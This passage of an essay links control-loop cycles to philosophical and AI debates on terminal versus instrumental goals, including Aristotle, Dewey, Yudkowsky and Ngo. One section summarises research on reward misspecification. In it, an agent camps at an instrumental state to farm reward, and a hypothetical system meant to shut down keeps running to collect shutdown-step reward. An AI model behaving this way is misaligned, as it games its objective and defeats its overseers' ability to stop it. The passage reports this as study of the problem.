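If a component contains several cycles, a loop product below 1 in each is not enough for stability. Duan and colleagues give an example that we can write as three loops. Loops 1 and 3 copy loop 2, while loop 2 takes the average of loops 1 and 3. Each of the two cycles has a loop product of 0.5, but the three loops can rest at any value they share, like the robot arms. For positive weights, the component is stable if the loop products sum to less than 1. When every pair of cycles shares a loop, as here, this condition is also necessary.

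### Three tests of a terminal goal

In a network without cycles, we could call a goal terminal if no other loop helped to set it. There are at least two other reasonable tests, and they can give different answers:

- **The arrow test:** no arrow from another loop enters this one.
- **The standard test:** the loop has a non-zero own standard.
- **The cutting test:** the loop keeps its goal if we cut every arrow entering it.

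Opinion research already distinguishes the first two. Proskurnikov and Tempo call people stubborn if nobody else can change their opinion, and prejudiced if a fixed opinion of their own keeps influencing them. Others may still influence a prejudiced person.

The cutting test resembles what Hyttinen and colleagues call a surgical intervention, which removes all the normal causes of a variable so that an experimenter can set its value. But the cutting test removes only the arrows into a loop from other loops and leaves that loop's own standard in place.

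We can compare the tests on the cycle {2,3,4} without loop 1, keeping all the weights at 0.5 and setting the loops' own standards to 70, 0 and 7.

| Loop | Arrow from another loop? | Own standard | Reference | Reference after cutting the arrows into this loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 70 | 84 | 70 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 7 | 28 | 7 |

All three loops fail the arrow test. Every loop in a component with two or more loops fails it, so the test can never separate the members of a cycle.

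The standard test separates loop 3, which fails it, from loops 2 and 4, which pass. But it does not put loops 2 and 4 in order, and each still helps set the other's reference.

Testing whether a loop's own standard is zero also has a technical flaw, because the answer can depend on the scale. If a frost-protection thermostat is set to 0 °C, its own standard is zero in Celsius but 32 in Fahrenheit. Opinion models avoid this problem by measuring how much weight a person gives to a fixed opinion, whatever its value. For control loops, we could likewise check whether anything other than the loops in the network helps to set the reference.

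The cutting test measures how much of its reference a loop keeps. Loop 2 keeps 83%, loop 4 keeps 25%, and loop 3 keeps nothing. If we count a goal as surviving only when at least half the reference remains, loop 4 passes the standard test but fails the cutting test. The difference can be much larger when the loop product is above 1. In the saturated pair, A can have a reference of 100 with an own standard of only 1, so cutting the arrow from B would reduce A's reference to 1.

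A loop can also pass the cutting test but fail the standard test. Suppose the robot arms rest at 30 degrees with no standards of their own, and the follower is built to hold its last reference if the connection fails. When we cut the arrow from the leader, the follower stays at 30 degrees because it has stored that reference, so it passes the cutting test even though it has no standard of its own.

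Cutting an arrow also changes the network. If we cut the arrow into loop 2, the cycle becomes the chain 2→3→4, with loop 2 at the top. Cutting the arrow into loop 3 gives 3→4→2, and cutting the arrow into loop 4 gives 4→2→3. Each loop is at the top of the chain when we test it, so we can use the cutting test to measure how much of its goal a loop would keep without the others, but not to find which loop ranks highest while the cycle is intact.

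## Can goals serve one another in a circle with none of them final?

The arrow, standard and cutting tests all define a terminal goal by how the loops are connected. Philosophers have long asked the related question of whether a person could want everything for the sake of something else. Aristotle thought this would make desire pointless, and much of the later discussion concerns one sentence in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

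### Aristotle's regress

Aristotle observes that some pursuits serve others, as bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves generalship. He then supposes that we want some end for its own sake, and everything else for the sake of that end. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since then "it will go on without limit" and desire would be "empty and futile". If both are true, he concludes, this end is the best good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics*, such a good is desirable for itself and not for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake.

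Several philosophers have accused Aristotle of a simple fallacy: inferring that all chains of purposes stop in the same place because every chain stops somewhere. In the six-loop network, for example, one chain of "why?" questions from loop 5 stops at loop 6 and another stops at loop 1. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, clears Aristotle of this charge but finds a subtler mistake.

Let Pxy mean that we pursue x because of y. In a control graph, the arrow would run from y to x. Vranas states Aristotle's two suppositions as follows:

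- A: there is an end x such that Pxx, and Pyx for every other end y.
- B: there is an end x such that Pxy is false for every other end y.

Vranas calls an end universal if it fits the description in A, and non-instrumental if it fits the description in B. Suppose a is universal. We then pursue every other end because of a, so no other end is non-instrumental. By B, at least one end is non-instrumental, so it must be a. There cannot be a second universal end, since we would then pursue a because of it, which would make a instrumental. Together, A and B imply that there is exactly one best good, and Aristotle does not have to derive A from B.

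In his argument for B, Aristotle mistakenly assumes that if chains of pursuit cannot go on without limit, some chain must stop at a non-instrumental end. But a finite chain can close into a circle. For example, we could pursue a because of b, b because of c, and c because of a, so that we pursue each of the three ends because of another. Assuming infinitely many ends would not help, since they could form infinitely many separate circles. Vranas calls the mistake excusable and thinks several commentators missed it, arguably including Aquinas.

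### A circle of two goals

A small example makes it easier to compare the replies. Suppose someone runs partly for its own sake and partly to sleep well, and sleeps partly for its own sake and partly to run well. Let R be the target for running in hours a week, and S the target for sleep in hours a night:

R = 0.8 + 0.4 S

S = 6 + 0.5 R

Running's own standard is 0.8 hours and sleep's is 6, and the loop product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The targets settle at 4 hours of running and 8 hours of sleep. Of the 4 hours of running, 3 come from the standard for sleep and 1 from the standard for running. The standard for running accounts for only half an hour of the 8 hours of sleep.

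If these are the runner's only ends, both are universal and both are instrumental. A is true and B is false, so there is no single best good.

### Attempts to rule out circles

Michael Wedin, whose reading of the sentence Vranas largely follows, suggests that Aristotle would count a circle as infinite, because in the *Physics* an operation that returns on itself has no limit. The runner's case gives this some appeal, because although the two goals form a circle, the particular nights and runs form an endless series. Tonight's sleep is for tomorrow's run, which is for tomorrow night's sleep, and so on. Vranas objects that this rules out too much, since an end that we pursue because of itself is a circle with one member and so would also be infinite. Yet Aristotle says that we choose honour, pleasure and understanding because of themselves.

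Bernard Williams attributes two assumptions to Aristotle. The first is transitivity, which means that if we pursue a because of b, and b because of c, we also pursue a because of c. The second is that we never pursue two different ends because of each other. Suppose we pursue a because of b, b because of c, and c because of a. By transitivity, we also pursue a because of c. We would then pursue a and c because of each other, which the second assumption forbids.

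This argument is valid, but it assumes that ends are partially ordered, which a circle puts in doubt. Vranas notes that Aristotle states neither assumption. He also proves that, given both, A is enough to establish a single best good, which would make B redundant in the sentence.

Richard Kraut argues for the asymmetry on the grounds that if a is desirable for the sake of b, then b is more desirable than a, and two things cannot each be more desirable than the other. Vranas replies that nothing is more desirable than itself, so this principle would also prevent us from pursuing anything because of itself. Kraut could restrict the principle to different ends, but Vranas asks why someone who accepts a circle of one should reject a circle of two. If a thing could create itself, he asks, why couldn't two things create each other? Vranas reads Aristotle as meaning only that b is at least as desirable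 as a, which allows a circle whose members are equally desirable.

Kraut's principle also has trouble with the runner because it compares whole ends, and each of the runner's goals serves the other only in part. Someone can sleep two extra hours for the sake of running and still find sleep more desirable. Kraut might answer that the end in question is the two extra hours, not sleep in general. But the extra hours also serve one another in a circle. Two extra hours of sleep add 0.8 hours of running, which add 0.4 hours of sleep, which add 0.16 hours of running. The series continues without limit, as Aristotle feared, but each trip round the circle adds only a fifth as much as the last, so the total is finite.

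Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object to circles on different grounds. A person whose ends form a circle might obtain all of them and still say "I gain nothing I really want", because they wanted none of them for its own sake. Vranas answers that this objection does not apply if some members of the circle are also pursued for themselves. Suppose we add Pcc to the circle, so that we pursue c because of itself as well as because of a. Obtaining c then gives us something we really want, but the circle still has no non-instrumental end. Vranas cites the philosopher C. D. C. Reeve's example of someone who plays the cello both for its own sake and to contribute to a string quartet.

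So the answer depends on what "final" means. If a final end is one we pursue because of nothing else, a circle can lack one and still contain things worth having. If a final end is just one we want for itself, both of the runner's goals are final, and Broadie and Rowe's objection applies to circles that have no such end. Vranas adds that people troubled by circles should speak of ends we pursue because of no end at all, instead of ends we pursue because of themselves. An own standard fits this description, since no loop in the network sets it.

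The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) argues more generally that if one thing derives its goodness from another, which derives its goodness from a third, the series must eventually reach something whose goodness is not derived. When the loops in a circle have no standards of their own and the loop product is below 1, their references settle at zero, which supports this argument. The ideal robot arms are a harder case. The circle explains why their angles match, but only their history explains which angle they share.

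Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, argues that Aristotle's claim about "empty and futile" desire appears to be false, but is plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. That reading would leave open whether some other kind of agent could do without final ends.

### Ends that limit other ends

One end can also govern another without being the source of its value. Richardson (1992), in *Degrees of Finality and the Highest Good in Aristotle*, distinguishes two ancient views of the ultimate end. Stoics and Neoplatonists in particular saw it as the source of other goods' value. On Richardson's reading, Aristotle saw it as regulating how we act and pursue other ends.

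In one of Richardson's examples, "giving away a moderate amount of money" is only a rough description of generosity, because a moderate gift that ignores the limits set by what is fine, or admirable, is not truly generous. The fine helps to specify what generosity is, rather than overriding it. Most ends need such limits from outside themselves, but the highest good contains its own, so Richardson denies that Aristotle wants us to have as much of it as possible.

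This is close to setting a reference signal. A reference also determines how much is enough, and a control loop corrects an excess as well as a shortage. Lear (2004) comes closer still in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good*, arguing that truthfulness in contemplation sets the standard for truthfulness in practical life. On this view, a virtuous choice is worth making for the sake of contemplation because it approximates that standard, even if another choice would lead to more contemplation. A follower arm relates to its leader in much the same way.

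The match is imperfect, though. What is fine affects what counts as generosity, and this is more like changing what a loop senses than changing its target. One end may also regulate another only some of the time. Richardson (1994), in *Ends in deliberation*, calls some ends more final than others because they regulate or override those others "at least in certain contexts", whereas a coupling weight applies all the time.

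Richardson's 1992 paper also has a counterpart to the cutting test. To test whether we want a thing for its own sake, we ask whether we would still welcome it if it brought us nothing further. Both of the runner's goals pass in part. The runner would still want 6 hours of sleep if sleep did not serve running, and 0.8 hours of running if running did not serve sleep.

Neither of these goals is an ultimate end in Richardson's sense, because each depends on the other for its limits. The pair comes closer, because the two equations determine both targets without reference to any other goal. Richardson considers a richer structure of this kind, in which we might seek virtue, honour and pleasure for themselves, but only in ways that let them support one another and contribute to contemplation. Happiness could then be a life that realises the whole structure. Goals that support one another can therefore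 belong to a larger order, just as a cycle becomes a single node in a condensation.

### Dewey's continuum of means and ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that the philosopher John Dewey thought means and ends determine each other's value. He rejected the idea that we first fix an end and then look for the means. For example, a person walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is narrow at one end, and the walker has poor balance and could be badly hurt in a fall. Getting to the lake now seems less attractive. It was only a provisional end, because the walker had not yet considered what reaching it would involve.

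The standard objection is that goals serving one another without a fixed final end lead to an infinite regress. Dewey accepts that each deliberation has to take some likes and dislikes as given, or nothing would guide it. But we can question them on another occasion. Every chain of "why?" questions therefore stops, though it may stop at a different point next time.

Dewey also thought that enjoying something for itself could make it a better means. In his chapter *Educational Values*, he writes that arithmetic, like poetry, should at some time be enjoyed for its own sake. A student who never enjoys it this way will get less out of it when they need to use it.

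Critics reply that Dewey has not shown the relation between means and ends to be symmetrical. The state of the log affects how much the walker wants to reach the lake, but the walker does not go to the lake for the sake of the log. The control graph supports the critics. The walker's goal of avoiding injury makes the lake less attractive, and the log only provides information about the danger. The arrows therefore form a chain from avoiding injury to reaching the lake to crossing the log.

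Unlike the walker's goals, the runner's are symmetric, since each sets part of the other. On Dewey's account, one of them can still be the end on a given occasion. When planning the week's runs, the runner might take 8 hours of sleep as given and treat running as the means. When choosing a bedtime before a race, the same person might take the running goal as given and treat sleep as the means. Each deliberation orders the two goals for that occasion, but not in general.

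### Circles of preference

A circle of service is different from a circle of preference, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch discussed circular preferences in 1945 in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, which represents each purpose as a closed circuit of nerves and a choice as one circuit inhibiting another. If the purposes form a ranking, we can draw the network on a flat page without crossing lines. If three purposes form a circle of preference, the drawing needs one crossing or a doughnut-shaped surface. McCulloch concludes that an animal with such a network is consistent, but its values have no common scale and no highest good.

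McCulloch's arrows show which of two conflicting goals is chosen, whereas an arrow in a control graph shows which goal sets another. Neither kind of circle requires the other. Three goals could form a circle of preference even if none of them served any other. The runner's two goals serve each other, but the runner might still always choose sleep when there is time for only one. Two goals are enough for a circle of service, but preferring A to B and B to A under the same conditions would be a contradiction.

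### Terminal goals in writing on AI

Writers on AI often distinguish between terminal and instrumental goals when discussing what a machine might pursue. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes reality as a web of events linked by cause and effect. We can usually judge terminal value by looking at a single event, or at least at the history up to some point, whatever happens later. Instrumental value depends on an event's real or expected future. The sum of all instrumental values isn't meaningful because it may count the same value twice.

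This definition works well for the runner, because events do not form a circle even when goals do. A night's sleep can have some value of its own and some value because of the next day's run, but the two are hard to separate. Sleep contributes 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 hours to the running target, but 0.2 of those hours come from running's own standard, passed around the circle and back to running. The definition also doesn't rank the goals, since both sleep and running have some local value.

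Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the distinction with a decision procedure. A utility function scores each outcome, and a separate function gives the probability of each outcome after each action. Suppose your sister has pneumonia, and her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her survival scores 1 and her death 0, the procedure chooses penicillin. Penicillin has no score of its own. If you came to believe that it caused pneumonia, you would no longer want to give it to her, but your desire for her to live would not change.

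The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused, and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll rarely change, because they came early and so many other genes now depend on them that they are hard to replace. Other plant genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Calling the chlorophyll genes terminal would therefore give good predictions, even though they are not really what evolution is for. Ngo suggests that human values develop in a similar way. We form strategies for achieving our early values, and the strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. We could then describe goals by which have power over which, and by how easy each is to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

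One reply is that we need the distinction because instrumental goals change when beliefs change. Someone who eats spinach only because it seems healthy has a reason to stop on learning that it isn't, while someone who eats chocolate for the taste doesn't need to believe it's healthy. Another is that strategies do not always become values. For example, many people do the same job for years without coming to love it.

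*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, another response to Ngo, replaces the two categories with a spectrum. Suppose you want caffeine and decide to get coffee, but the machine is broken and you settle for tea. The goal of getting coffee should stop influencing you, so the goal of getting caffeine needs a way to turn it off. A managed goal is controlled by another goal in this way, and an unmanaged goal is at the root of a tree of such goals. But a tree has no cycles, and in the runner's circle each goal partly manages the other, so neither is at the root.

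The belief test gives clear answers about the runner, but it does not pick out one terminal goal:

| What the runner believes | Running target (hours a week) | Sleep target (hours a night) |
|---|---|---|
| Each helps the other | 4 | 8 |
| Running does not help sleep | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Sleep does not help running | 3.2 | 6 |
| Neither helps the other | 0.8 | 6 |

Both targets change with the runner's beliefs, but neither disappears. In Yudkowsky's terms, each goal's own standard would belong in the utility function, and the coupling weights would depend on beliefs. The test therefore separates two parts of each goal but not the goals from each other. Ngo's description fits more easily because it lets each goal have some power over the other. Under that description, running would also be easier to replace than sleep, because without the other's support running keeps only 20% of its target, while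 sleep keeps 75%.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Treating a means as partly an end can be harmful, even if most goals are mixtures of the two. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, present a simple model in which it leads to the worst possible result.

An agent moves among three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward, M. In the common state, the agent can try to move to the instrumental goal, but each attempt succeeds with only a small probability, ε. At the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal it then returns immediately to the common state. The agent does best if it always tries to move.

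If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full trip lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 a step. A designer who wants to encourage progress might give the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1. A full trip would then earn 105, or about 1.03 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal would earn 5 a step. An agent that maximises this reward stays there permanently, and under the original rewards it earns −1 a step. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental goal has the same effect.

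Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value, where the value of a state is the future reward it leads to, measured relative to the average. Apart from scale and starting point, a conflated reward has the form

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of conflation. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent ends up earning −1 a step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example above, a β of just over 0.02 is enough.

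A system that learns rewards from human choices can easily conflate means with ends. People often choose an option because of what it leads to. If the system assumes that they choose it for its immediate reward, it will attribute the value of the end to the means. Marklund and colleagues show that one common method can recover the value function instead of the reward when it learns from comparisons between single steps.

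They connect the result with an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed there and stayed. They also suggest that a system meant to shut down might earn reward for each step towards shutdown, and so keep running to earn more.

The problem arises when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and when other states are easy to revisit and have high value but low reward. The theorem about β covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real settings.

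Their model has a clear means and a clear end, but the same mistake can happen in a circle. Suppose an assistant observes that the runner aims for 4 hours of running and 8 hours of sleep. It knows that each helps the other, but it takes both numbers to be own standards. It then calculates

R = 4 + 0.4 S

S = 8 + 0.5 R

and recommends 9 hours of running a week and 12.5 hours of sleep a night. This is the double-counting that Arbital describes, because the original targets already include what each goal contributes to the other. To avoid it, the assistant does not need to decide which goal is terminal. It needs to know how much of each target would remain if the runner no longer wanted it for the sake of the other.

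## Does a difference in speed put the loops of a cycle in order?

In every cascade described so far, the loop that sets a reference signal is slower than the loop that receives it. A room warms more slowly than the water in its radiators, and the soldier's arm resists a push at once but takes seconds to follow the helicopter. If slower loops always set the reference signals of faster ones, we could rank the loops in a cycle by measuring how quickly each one settles. The slowest loop's goal would be the end, and the faster loops' goals would be means to it.

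A difference in speed does not put the loops of a cycle in a strict order, although engineering practice and a well-known theorem both seem to suggest that it does. When the loops have their own standards, speed affects how the references reach equilibrium but not where that equilibrium is. Speed matters more when the references depend on history, but even then it only gives some loops more influence than others.

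### Speed in cascade control

A loop's time constant is the time it takes to cover about 63% of the distance to a new reference. After two time constants it has covered 86.5%, after three 95%, and after four 98%. Skogestad measures the timescale separation of a cascade by dividing the outer loop's time constant by the inner loop's, and recommends a ratio between 4 and 10.

There are two arguments for the lower figure. After four time constants, the inner loop has almost finished responding, so the outer loop can safely change its reference again. The second argument concerns oscillation. In the simplest model of a cascade, where the outer loop has time constant τ₁ and the inner loop τ₂, disturbances grow or fade at rates s that solve

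τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

The loops oscillate whenever τ₁ is less than 4τ₂, because the solutions are then complex. At a ratio of 3 or less, the loops interfere with each other and perform worse.

The higher figure leaves a safety margin. If low gas pressure halves the burner's effect, the water loop in the heated house takes about twice as long to settle, so a ratio of 10 falls to 5, and a ratio of 5 would fall to 2.5. But larger ratios make the upper loops slower. In a cascade of four loops with a ratio of 10 at each step, if the bottom loop has a time constant of one second, the top loop has one of about 17 minutes. With a ratio of 5, it would be about two minutes.

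In a master's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, *Tuning of cascade control systems*, Vassnes (2024) looked for a more exact rule by simulating a tank whose level is controlled through a valve. Vassnes searched for the outer time constant that worked best on average across 36 variations of the process. The best ratio of the outer time constant to the inner one depended on the process delays and on how much the valve's response could weaken. It ranged from 5.5 to 14 when the response could fall to a quarter of normal, and from 8 to 19 when it could fall to a tenth. A ratio that was too small did more harm than one that was too large.

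Vassnes concludes that 5 is a better lower limit for the ratio than 4, but found no upper limit and no simple rule. Even the lower limit isn't firm, because the best ratio was about 3 in three of the seven cases when Vassnes replaced the tank with a process that settles by itself.

*Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control* (Franks and Worley, 1956) compared cascade control with a single controller on seven processes simulated on an analog computer. Each process had two parts in series, and the ratio of the main lag in the second part to that in the first ranged from zero to 10. For ratios between 1 and 10, the cascade handled a change of setpoint three to five times better than a single controller, with the greatest advantage when the two lags were equal. For disturbances inside the inner loop, the advantage was greatest at a ratio of 10, reaching 2,000 to 1.

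These are ratios of lags in the process, not of the loops' time constants, so we can't compare them directly with Skogestad's rule. They do suggest that a difference in speed helps mainly because the inner loop can correct its own disturbances early.

None of this evidence comes from cycles. In a cascade, engineers first decide which loop will set the other's reference, then tune the speeds to match, so speed follows rank by design. Ranking the loops of a cycle by speed requires the reverse inference, from speed to rank.

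### Singular perturbation

A branch of mathematics called singular perturbation might seem to justify that inference. It deals with systems in which some quantities change much faster than others. Kokotovic (1983), in *Applications Of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems*, starts from the model

x′ = f(x, z)

ε z′ = g(x, z)

where x is the slow quantity, z is the fast one, a prime means rate of change, and ε is a small positive number. For two loops, ε is roughly the fast time constant divided by the slow one. The method has three steps:

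1. Set ε to zero. The second equation becomes 0 = g(x, z), which gives the value at which z settles for each value of x.
2. Put this value into the first equation, which then describes x alone.
3. Hold x constant and use the second equation to find how z first moves to its settled value.

Tikhonov's theorem gives conditions under which this works. The settled value of z must be isolated rather than part of a continuous range. With x held constant, z must return to this value after a small disturbance, and must start close enough to reach it. The return must not become arbitrarily slow as x changes. Under these conditions, the error in x over a fixed period is at most proportional to ε, and so is the error in z after its first quick movement.

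The fast quantity's starting value can change the path of the slow quantity. In one of Kokotovic's examples, the fast quantity has three possible resting values, and the middle one, 2, is unstable. The fast quantity moves to 4 if it starts above 2 and to the lowest value if it starts below 2, and the slow quantity follows a different path in each case. In both cases the approximation is almost indistinguishable from the exact solution, even though ε is 0.3.

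In a real system ε is never zero, so we also need to know how large it can be. *Output feedback control using state observers* (Saha, Valasek and Famularo, 2019) designs controllers for systems with a slow position and a fast velocity, and proves that these systems are stable if ε is below a certain limit.

We can apply the method to the pair of loops A and B from earlier, whose coupling weights are 0.1 and 0.8. Let A have a time constant of 1 and B a time constant of 0.05, so that B is 20 times as fast:

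r_A′ = −r_A + b_A + 0.1 r_B

0.05 r_B′ = −r_B + b_B + 0.8 r_A

If r_A is constant, r_B has a single resting value, b_B + 0.8 r_A, and approaches it from any starting point. The conditions of the theorem therefore hold. Putting the resting value into the first equation gives

r_A′ = −0.92 r_A + b_A + 0.1 b_B

This is a good approximation. Suppose both references start at zero and A's own standard rises from 0 to 1. After one unit of time, A's reference is 0.654 by the approximation and 0.652 exactly, and B's is 0.523 by the approximation and 0.505 exactly.

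The pair now looks like a cascade. B covers 95% of the distance to its target in 0.15 time units, during which A's reference hardly changes. A responds almost entirely to the value B settles at. We might conclude that B's goal is a means to A's.

However, the simplified equation still contains b_B. Setting ε to zero removes B's delay but leaves B's own standard and its effect on A. If we swap the time constants, so that B is the slow loop, the same steps give

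r_B′ = −0.92 r_B + b_B + 0.8 b_A

B now looks like the outer loop, even though we haven't changed any arrow, any coupling weight or either loop's own standard. Each loop therefore serves the other as much as it did before.

### A cycle whose loops have own standards

At equilibrium neither reference is changing, so r_A′ and r_B′ are both zero. The time constants only multiply these derivatives, so they drop out of the equations. When each loop's own standard is 10, the references still settle at 11.96 and 19.57, whichever loop is faster.

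The relative speeds of the loops can determine whether a cycle settles. For example, three loops in a cycle with weights of 2, 2 and −2.5 have a loop product of −10. If all three are equally fast, their references swing back and forth by growing amounts. If one loop is ten times slower than the other two, the references settle. But a cycle with positive weights and a loop product above 1 is unstable at any speeds.

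Speed might still affect how strongly A and B influence each other before they settle. The table compares two kinds of disturbance. In the first, one loop's own standard rises by 1 and stays there. In the second, a reference is briefly displaced by 1 and is then free to return.

| Time since the disturbance | Change in B when A's own standard rises | Change in A when B's own standard rises | Change in B when A's reference is displaced | Change in A when B's reference is displaced |
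|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.014 | 0.680 | 0.00425 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.063 | 0.334 | 0.00209 |
| Eventually | 0.870 | 0.109 | 0 | 0 |

After a lasting change in an own standard, A's effect on B is always 8 times B's effect on A. To see why, let T_A and T_B be the time constants, and let y be either of the two changes. Combining the equations gives

T_A T_B y″ + (T_A + T_B) y′ + 0.92 y = c

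where y″ is the rate at which y′ changes. The constant c is 0.8 for A's effect on B and 0.1 for B's effect on A. Both changes start from rest and follow the same equation, so one is always 8 times the other. Swapping T_A and T_B leaves the equation unchanged, so it makes no difference to either effect which loop is the slow one.

This is exactly true only for two loops. In a longer cycle, the path from one loop to another can pass through different loops than the path back. The ratio between the two effects can then change over time and depend on the loops' speeds, but its final value doesn't depend on them.

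A brief displacement gives a much larger ratio, 160 to 1. The coupling weights again account for a factor of 8, and the difference in speed accounts for the remaining factor of 20. When displaced, A's reference takes about one unit of time to return, and B can follow it for most of that time, whereas B's reference returns before A has moved much.

By this measure, speed can even reverse the ranking. If A were the fast loop and B the slow one, displacing B would affect A 2.5 times as much as displacing A would affect B.

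But the extra factor of 20 depends on what we count as an equal disturbance. To move A's reference by one unit in a short time, we have to raise A's own standard 20 times as far as B's, or keep it raised 20 times as long. If we apply the same brief pulse to each loop's own standard, the ratio returns to 8 to 1. A slow loop takes longer to recover from a displacement, but this doesn't make its goal more of an end.

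### A cycle whose references depend on history

Speed has a lasting effect when the loops have no standards of their own and the loop product is exactly 1. The two ideal robot arms that copy each other are an example. If r_A and r_B are their angles,

r_A′ = α(r_B − r_A)

r_B′ = β(r_A − r_B)

where α and β are the rates at which the arms respond. Multiply the first equation by β and the second by α, then add them. The right-hand sides cancel, so β r_A + α r_B never changes. When the arms meet, their angles are equal, and the shared angle must be

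(β r_A(0) + α r_B(0))/(α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 20, arm A is slow and its starting angle gets a weight of 20/21, or about 95%. If A starts at 30 degrees and B at 75, they meet at 32.1 degrees. If they swap starting angles, they meet at 72.9 degrees.

Singular perturbation predicts that A will stay at exactly 30 degrees and B will join it, which rounds A's weight up from 95% to 100%. The fast arm keeps some influence at any finite speed ratio, so the rounding error disappears only as the ratio becomes infinite. In that limit, the slow arm doesn't respond to the fast one at all, so the arrow into it has no effect and the cycle is broken.

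Kokotovic describes an electrical version of this pair, in which a small resistor connects two capacitors. Charge flows between them until their voltages match. Since the total charge barely changes meanwhile, the shared voltage is an average of the starting voltages, weighted by capacitance. The larger capacitor's voltage changes more slowly for a given current, and its starting voltage has more weight in the average. The centre of mass of several objects follows the same formula, with masses in place of capacitances.

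A difference in speed has only a temporary effect if either arm has a standard of its own. Suppose, as before, that the follower's reference gives 10% weight to a fixed angle of 60 degrees and 90% to the leader's angle. Let the leader be 20 times slower and start at 30 degrees, with the follower at 75. After 0.2 time units the leader is at about 32.5 degrees and the follower at about 36, so both are close to the leader's starting angle. Both arms then drift to 60 degrees, with a time constant of about 10 time units. If the leader were even slower, they would still settle at 60 degrees, but later.

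### Consensus in directed networks

Control engineers call it consensus when connected units settle at a shared value. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, show how the formula for two arms extends to larger networks. Each unit moves towards the values of the units that influence it:

x_i′ = sum over j of a_ij(x_j − x_i)

where x_i is the value of unit i, and a_ij is how strongly unit j attracts it. If every unit can reach every other, all the values converge on a weighted average of the starting values. The weights are those for which the weighted sum of all the values never changes, just as β r_A + α r_B never changes for the arms. If each unit's incoming and outgoing attractions have the same total, all the weights are equal.

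Slowing a unit down increases its weight. If we divide unit i's rate by T_i, we have to multiply its weight by T_i to keep the weighted sum constant, and then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1. Unit i's influence is therefore proportional to T_i times the weight it gets from its position in the network.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues discuss an example of this from work on vehicles moving in formation, in which each vehicle's rate is divided by its number of neighbours. If the connections run both ways, each vehicle's weight is then proportional to its number of neighbours. When one vehicle is connected to four others that have no other connections, each of the five has a weight of 1/5 before the rates are divided. Dividing them makes the central vehicle four times slower, raises its weight to 1/2 and lowers the weight of each of the others to 1/8.

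The formula also applies to the cycle {2,3,4} from the six-loop network, if we delete loops 1 and 6 and let each remaining loop copy the loop that sets it. With time constants of 1, 1 and 8, the starting references of loops 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 10%, 10% and 80%. Loop 4 therefore ranks highest by influence, even though all three loops still serve one another.

Loop 5 also copies loop 3, but no other loop copies loop 5. Even if loop 5 were a thousand times slower than the rest, it would not affect the shared value and would only take longer to reach it. In *A Primer on Laplacian Dynamics in Directed Graphs*, Veerman and Lyons (2020) prove in general that only units in a source component, which they call a cabal, have positive weights. Slowing a unit outside the cabals doesn't change the final values, because it only multiplies a weight that is already zero.

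A network may have several source components with different values. If we put loop 6 back, and loop 5 takes the average of loops 3 and 6, loop 5 settles halfway between the cycle's shared value and loop 6's reference. Veerman and Lyons show how to calculate each source component's share in each unit's final value. These shares don't depend on speed either, because slowing a unit down doesn't change the values at which it stops moving. Speed can therefore shift influence among the loops within a source component, but it can't change the order of the condensation.

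### Ranking loops by speed

Ranking the loops by time constant would order every pair that doesn't tie, including pairs in which neither loop serves the other. In the six-loop network, for example, loops 1 and 6 don't serve each other, directly or indirectly, yet one of them is almost certainly slower. We could also rank the loops by weight or price. For any of these rankings, we would need a reason to think that it reflected which goal serves which.

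Ranking loops by speed can also give the wrong order when the control graph is clear. Suppose a carbon monoxide alarm detects a dangerous level within seconds and lowers the room loop's reference from 20 °C to 5 °C, which turns off the burner. The alarm is a control loop because it acts to keep the gas below a limit. The arrow runs from the alarm to the room loop, so the room loop's new target is a means to safety. Ranking by speed would put the room loop above the alarm because the room loop is much slower.

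Industrial plants have a similar arrangement. Skogestad writes that the most valuable things to control are usually the limits at which a plant runs most profitably, such as a maximum pressure. Yet engineers usually move tight control of these limits into the faster layers, because looser control would require running the plant at a safety margin from the limit, which can be costly.

Measuring how often each loop's reference changes, instead of how quickly the loop responds, gives the right answer for the alarm but doesn't help with a cycle. The alarm's limit may stay the same for years, while people adjust the room temperature every day. In the pair of loops A and B, however, a lasting change in either loop's own standard moves both references. After B's first quick response, both references approach their final values with the same time constant of about 1.09, because B is following A.

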